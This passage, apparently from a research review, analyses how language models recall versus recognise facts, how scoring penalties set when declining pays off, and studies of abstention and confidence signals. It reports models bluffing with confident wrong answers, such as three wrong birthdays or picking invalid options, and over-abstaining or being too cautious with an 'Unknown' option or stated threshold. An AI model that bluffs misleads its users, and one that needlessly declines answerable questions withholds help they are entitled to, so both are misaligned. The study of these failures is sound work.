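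If the 300 replies are typical, format and length account for about 16 of the 21 points lost on TriviaQA. This split is rough because the 21 points are a net loss, and the model may also have gained some answers. The remaining errors include wrong names, refusals, and valid answers that exact match rejected for other reasons. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 answers, so some failures outside the format category were also reversible.

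The fall from 65% to 44% is therefore much weaker evidence of lost recall than it appears. In most of the inspected cases, the model seems to have given the right fact but failed the grader's test of form by saying too much. The token rankings support this, since the first token of the right answer was still the model's top choice about as often after the medical training as before. In the pruned models of Wen and colleagues, that token had typically slipped to third or fourth place, which is a different problem because the model then tends to start with the wrong name.

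Chen and colleagues also report an F1 score, which gives partial credit for matching words. It fell less, from 71.0% to 56.6%, but it too penalises long replies. A ten-word reply that contains a correct two-word answer scores only 33%, because eight of its words do not match. The penalty for long replies may explain much of the most extreme result, for Qwen2.5-3B. Its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 30.6% to 1.0%, but its F1 score was still 13.6%, so many of its replies must have shared words with the right answer.

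Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities on Wikipedia text close to those of the original model. It raised Llama's TriviaQA score from 44.0% to 51.6%, while ordinary training on the same text lowered it to 32.9%. An exact-match score can rise because a model returns to short answers as well as because it recalls more facts, so part of this gain may come from the shorter answers. Grading the same replies by whether they contain the right answer would separate the two effects.

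## What the gap means for when a model should decline to answer

Suppose a test gives a model one point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives none for "I don't know". Suppose also, with invented numbers, that on the same set of facts the model is right 20% of the time when it has to recall the answer and 80% of the time when it can pick from options. If it cannot tell in advance which questions it will get right, it should decline all the open questions, where answering would score an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points each, and answer all the multiple-choice ones, where it would average 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. Because the facts are the same in both cases, a list of facts the model "knows" is not enough to decide when it should decline.

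A model that could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would do even better. On 100 open questions, it would answer 20, decline 80, and score 20 points instead of 0.

### How confident a model needs to be

Kalai and colleagues, whose theorem links errors in judging answers to errors in producing them, also propose a general version of this scoring rule. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

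p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering beats declining exactly when p is greater than t. The last two columns below apply this rule to the invented model.

| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Open question, 20% right | Multiple choice, 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.2 | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

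(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) At a threshold of 90%, the model should decline even when it is shown the options.

The exam penalty described earlier, 1/(m − 1) points for m options, is the same rule with t = 1/m. With four options, the threshold is 25%, the chance that a blind guess is correct.

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit. They argue that developers who optimise models for such tests are training them to bluff, and they want testers to add penalties to the main benchmarks and state the confidence threshold in each question. A tester could then vary the threshold and check whether the model's accuracy and error rates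 change as they should.

Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not be enough to make it decline when it doesn't. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

### A response for each result

The earlier table sorted facts by whether a model recognises them and whether it produces them. Each combination calls for a different response, and researchers have tested only some of these responses.

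| Result | Possible response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised and produced | Answer | Follows from the scoring rule if the model is right often enough |
| Recognised but not produced | Think longer | Tested, with gains that vary by model and type of fact |
| | Search, or ask the user for candidates | Proposals, supported indirectly by recognition scores |
| | Decline if these fail | Follows from the scoring rule |
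| Produced but not recognised | Check again, search or decline | Researchers have tested self-checking, with unstable results |
| Neither recognised nor produced | Search or decline | Thinking recovers few facts that a model has not encoded |

Thinking has the best support. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovers many of the facts that models have encoded but do not otherwise know, and few of those they have not encoded. Xia and colleagues tried it on words that models had failed to name in 21 attempts. Over five samples, telling the models to think step by step recovered the right word for 31.1 percentage points more of the English failures than a plain retry did, but for only 5.8 points more of the Chinese ones. A word counted as recovered if it appeared in any of the five samples, so a single answer would be right less often.

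Thinking can help a model recover some answers without making it worthwhile to answer every question. If thinking raised the invented model's accuracy on open questions from 20% to 45%, answering them all would still lose an average of 0.1 points per question at a threshold of 50%. The model would have to think first and then judge whether each new answer was likely enough to be correct.

Search makes the task closer to recognition, because the results contain candidate answers. Davidson and colleagues did not test search, but they point out that a model still has to verify what it finds to choose among the candidates. Search should therefore work well for facts that a model recognises but does not produce, although a good source might help just as much with facts that are new to the model.

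Users sometimes already have candidates, like Alice and Bob with their two basketball scores. Asking the model to check both scores settled more disputes in Alice's favour than asking it for the score. When the user has no candidates, the model could offer several answers, and the user might recognise the right one. But the right answer may not be among them. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, it was missing from 1,000 samples for more than half of the questions. The model could also give a less specific answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "Sometime in autumn" for a birthday, which can be right when any exact date would be a guess.

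The whole table is also hard to apply in practice, because a tester can place a fact in it only by showing the model the right answer, and in ordinary use nobody has marked that answer in advance. The model has to choose its response based on its own uncertain signals. If the model or the user lists candidate answers, the right one may not be among them.

### When every option is wrong

A model that chooses the best option on a list does well as long as the list contains the right answer. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) asked models questions with two wrong options and no "none of these". One question asked for 0 + 0 and offered 1 and 4. A model passed if it either said that both options were wrong or gave the right answer anyway.

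The prompts told the model to reply only with A or B. One version also warned that the answer might not be listed, and another required a choice even if both options were wrong. The table gives results on simple addition for four models from 2024. The second column comes from a control test in which one option was right.

| Model | Accuracy with one right option | Passed, with a warning | Passed, with no hint | Passed, when required to choose |
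|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.5% | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |

GPT-4o can add, so its failures on these sums don't show that it lacks knowledge. Much of the problem is that models follow the instruction to write only A or B. Llama averaged 80.2% on a set of such sums across six versions of the prompt, compared with 42.5% with the original wording. Letting models reason step by step also helped a lot. Góral and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern on MMLU questions.

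Training lowered some scores and raised others. With no hint, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B passed 99% of the addition questions, while the version trained on human preferences passed 16%. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after training to follow instructions, then rose to 100% after further preference training.

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each, removed the right option, and told models to write "ABSTAIN" if no option was valid. A right answer earned 4 points, a wrong answer lost 1, and abstaining scored 0. To exclude questions that a model could not solve, the last column below includes only those it had answered correctly in every run while the right option was still there. The study also tested two of the models on 340 MMLU questions from mixed subjects.

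| Model | Questions | Accuracy with the right option present | Picked a wrong option once it was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Mathematics | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mathematics | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Mathematics | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | Mixed subjects | 94.0% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mixed subjects | 75.9% | 32.7% |

The mixed-subject results are more relevant to factual knowledge, and they are much worse than the mathematics results. This may be because a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and find that it is not among the options, whereas a model that recognises a fact but cannot produce it would have no answer to look for. However, Kim and Jung caution against a direct comparison because the two sets also differ in size and in the number of options.

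Changing the penalty from 1 point to half a point or 2 points made little difference. This is a weak test of whether models respond to the stakes, because all three penalties are small next to the 4-point reward, giving confidence thresholds for answering of only 11%, 20% and 33%. The prompt's wording mattered far more. When the prompt gave the penalties but did not mention that every option might be wrong, Gemini 3 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of the mathematics questions it had reliably solved, compared with 9.1% when the prompt did mention it.

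These results limit what a developer can conclude from a high recognition score. The hypothetical model with 80% accuracy averages 0.6 points only if the options include the right answer. If half of the lists lacked it and the model always chose an option, its accuracy would fall to 40% and its average score to −0.2.

### Declining in one format but not another

Models also decline at very different rates depending on how they are asked. The smallest model that Davidson and colleagues tested, GPT 5.4 nano, declined most open questions about the less widely reported facts, such as lottery numbers. It got none of the open questions right, so declining was its best option. But when the researchers proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, the model never declined, although only 39% of its verdicts were right. If a right verdict earned one point and a wrong one lost one point, the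 model would have lost an average of 0.22 points per question.

None of the other five models declined a verification question either. On open questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined most often on the lottery, less on basketball and least on share prices, which matches how difficult each topic was for it. The two smaller Gemini models never declined an open question. The verification questions asked for a "True" or "False" verdict, which may have made models less likely to decline. Even so, a developer who tested abstention only with open questions would have missed the problem in GPT 5.4 nano.

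Offering "Unknown" as an answer can make a model abstain too often. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) added this option to true-or-false logic questions, and three models' accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. A meaningless third option such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

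When Ling and colleagues removed the option to decline and asked the same questions again, the models got about 66% right. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could have answered. But guessing alone would give 50%, and whether 66% accuracy justifies answering depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is set so that answering gains points only above 50% accuracy, the models would gain an average of 0.32 points per question by answering. If that threshold is 75%, they would lose 0.36 and should decline.

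The logic questions also differ from tests of memory because they ask whether a conclusion follows from given premises. For other items in the datasets, "Unknown" is the correct label because the premises don't settle the matter. A model that chooses "Unknown" may therefore be making a logical mistake rather than indicating that it doesn't know. This would fit another result from the study, in which the models explained at least 94.6% of these abstentions by saying the question was unanswerable.

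On multiple-choice questions, "Unknown" had little effect, but models rarely chose it when they should have. GPT-5.4 nano chose it for 2.4% of MMLU questions and got about 22% wrong.

Doctors would want a model to decline when a case description leaves out something essential. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this with multiple-choice medical questions in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key information removed, and one with both changes. They measured a model's uncertainty by the number of options it could not rule out. They used 30% of the questions to find a cut-off that would keep the right option 90% of the time, then counted how many options passed it on the remaining questions.

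Adding the option to abstain raised this measure more than removing key information did. Part of the increase may occur simply because an extra option takes some of the probability and can itself pass the cut-off. Step-by-step reasoning and larger models improved abstention little.

Machcha and colleagues also had people judge whether declining was appropriate when information was missing, and they said it was in 77.55% of cases. The model declined in 13.16% of those. When it did decline, the judges agreed 71.43% of the time. The smallest sample that fits all three percentages is 49 questions, with 38 that called for declining and 7 that the model declined, 5 of them appropriately. A model that declined at random would have been right about 78% of the time, so these figures are no evidence that the model chose the right questions to decline. The sample seems too small to support much more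 than that. The study also covers questions that lack information, not facts the model can't recall, and these are different reasons to decline.

### Which test should set the training labels

Developers can train a model to decline, but they first have to decide which questions it should decline. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) presented an early method in *R-Tuning*. As *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes it, the developer finds the questions a model cannot answer correctly, then trains it to answer them with a refusal such as "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues report that this made models better at answering known questions and declining unknown ones, and that the ability carried over to other tasks.

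Whether a model counts as unable to answer correctly depends on the test. When the model recognises a fact but does not produce it, a recall test gives the label "decline" and a recognition test gives the label "answer". In the data of Xia and colleagues, the choice of test would reverse the label for 92% of the English naming failures with a clear recognition result, and for 83% of the Chinese ones.

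An invented example shows the drawback of labelling facts with each test. Of 100 facts, a model can both produce and recognise 50, recognise but not produce 30, and do neither for 20. The developer uses one of the tests to label every fact as known or unknown, and the model learns to follow those labels exactly, whatever form the question takes. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1.

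| Labels come from | Open questions | Score | Multiple choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall test | 50 right, 50 declined | +50 | 50 right, 50 declined | +50 |
| Recognition test | 50 right, 30 wrong, 20 declined | +20 | 80 right, 20 declined | +80 |

Training on labels from a recognition test encourages a model to attempt open questions that it will get wrong. Training on labels from a recall test teaches it to decline multiple-choice questions that it would get right, and may also teach it to decline open questions that it could answer after thinking. If thinking would let the model recall 15 of the 30 facts, training it on labels from a recall test without thinking would make it decline questions about all 15, so it would lose those points on open questions too.

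This is arithmetic, not an experiment, and real models would not follow the labels so neatly. It is still a reason to label each question in the form users will ask it, with thinking switched on if it will be on in use. The same fact could then be labelled "decline" as an open question and "answer" as a multiple-choice one.

A developer who uses recognition labels must also decide what to train the model to say. Training it on the correct answer might teach it to produce the fact. But Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and others in which training on new facts could at first reduce made-up answers and later increase them. It is unclear whether a fact the model already recognises would count as new in this sense.

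Even within multiple choice, different methods give conflicting results about what a model knows. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for deciding, on each question, whether the model knows the answer. They include asking the model how confident it is, asking it whether its own answer is correct, training a classifier on its activations, and adding "none of the above" to the options.

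The lowest agreement was 7%, between stated confidence and the "none of the above" option, for the small model Mistral-7B on HellaSwag. If a developer labeled training questions with both methods, 93% of the questions would get opposite labels. On MMLU, the same two methods agreed on 54% of the questions. Two coin flips would agree half the time, so 7% cannot come from random noise. The methods rejected very different shares of questions, so much of the disagreement may come from their different thresholds for rejecting a question rather than from how they rank the questions.

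Shuffling the options also changed many decisions about whether to answer. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, the decision changed on 7% to 37% of the questions, depending on the method. It changed most often when the method was to ask the model whether its own answer was correct. Although this is the most direct way to find answers that a model produces but does not recognise as correct, its instability makes it an unreliable basis for handling them.

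### Asking the model or measuring it

A model could in principle report that it recognises a fact but cannot recall it, as people do when a name is on the tip of their tongue. Xia and colleagues tested this by letting models answer with the word, a code for having it on the tip of the tongue, or a code for not knowing it. If the reports were informative, models would use the tip-of-the-tongue code more often for words they later recognise than for words they don't.

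Xia and colleagues found no clear difference in the odds of a tip-of-the-tongue report between recognised and unrecognised words. When they asked right after rejecting the model's wrong answer, the odds ratio was 1.06, where 1 means no difference, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 1.50. When they asked in a new conversation, the ratio was 0.90.

How often a model reports having a word on the tip of its tongue depends mostly on its family. In a wider comparison of 14 models in English, Gemma 3 27B gave 4 such reports and Mistral-7B gave 1,468, while the number of words that models recognised but could not name ranged only from 132 to 521. A product that offered candidates whenever the model made such a report would hardly ever offer them with Gemma 3 27B but would do so constantly with Mistral-7B.

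Signals that researchers compute from the model are more useful for predicting whether it will name a word correctly. Xia and colleagues tested four:

- the variety of its 20 sampled answers, measured as entropy
- P(True) for its own answer
- a classifier on its activations
- the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked beforehand whether it could recognise the word among four options

Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, with entropy and P(True) scoring higher than the classifier. When models instead stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, their ratings were at chance. With a prompt that encouraged them to use the full scale, the ratings scored only 0.50 to 0.59.

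The difference between scores of 0.52 and 0.84 can determine whether a model should answer any questions at all. Suppose the signal of the model that gets 20 of 100 open questions right follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. With a score of 0.84 and a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the best cut-off would let through about 8 right answers and 4 wrong ones, for a total of 4 points. Declining everything would earn 0 points, and a perfect signal would earn 20. With a score of 0.52, the model should decline every question.

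Entropy can also miss confident mistakes. It is calculated as

H = −Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

where qᵢ is the share of samples that give answer i. Three different birthdays in three attempts give the highest possible value for three samples, a clear warning. But Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" every time when the right word was "unilateralism", which gives an entropy of zero, the same as for a fact it knows perfectly.

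The signals also take different amounts of computation to obtain. Entropy needs 20 samples, and P(True) needs an answer and then a second pass to judge it. The classifier and the probability of "Yes" are available before the model has written anything, so a system could use them to decide whether to search or think longer before answering. However, the average failure rate of the other five models on the same word predicted failure better than any of the classifiers did. The classifiers may therefore largely be detecting how hard the word is rather than anything particular to the model.

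None of the signals reliably separated words that a model recognises from words it does not, apart from a partial exception in English. They can indicate that an answer is likely to be wrong, but not whether offering candidates would help. One proposal is that a system could instead try the easiest remedy, such as thinking, and then measure its confidence again. This would still fail on mistakes as consistent as "isolationism".

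### Do models act on their confidence?

A confidence signal helps a model decline only if it affects what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied this with 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, converted to multiple choice with four options. They first recorded how confident a model was in its choice. Then they asked the same question again with a fifth option to abstain and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

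GPT-4o's initial confidence predicted its abstentions much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. It was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%. The other models' abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained only 4% of the time.

Whether GPT-4o gained from abstaining depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Without the option to abstain, it got 63.7% of the questions right and 36.3% wrong. With it, the model got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the rest. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, its average score falls from 0.27 to 0.17. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, its score rises from −0.45 to −0.10. Abstaining raises the score once the penalty exceeds about 1.5 points, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 60%.

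To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed the activations in a "low confidence" direction, and on 7.0% when they pushed them the opposite way. They had found this direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred a real option over abstaining with questions where that preference was weak. The direction may therefore represent readiness to answer as much as confidence in the answer, which makes the evidence about confidence less direct.

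Kumaran and colleagues also told models to abstain below a stated confidence, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend, though without a points system. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When it was 80% confident and the threshold was 46%, it still abstained about half the time. Gemma 3 27B largely ignored the same instruction, and the researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find one that worked well. So a tester who states the threshold in each question cannot assume that a model will apply it as written.

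All of these results come from recognition tests. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, Gemma's activations held almost no information about how confident it would be. The experiment measured confidence in a choice among the options, and a model that has to recall an answer is given no options.
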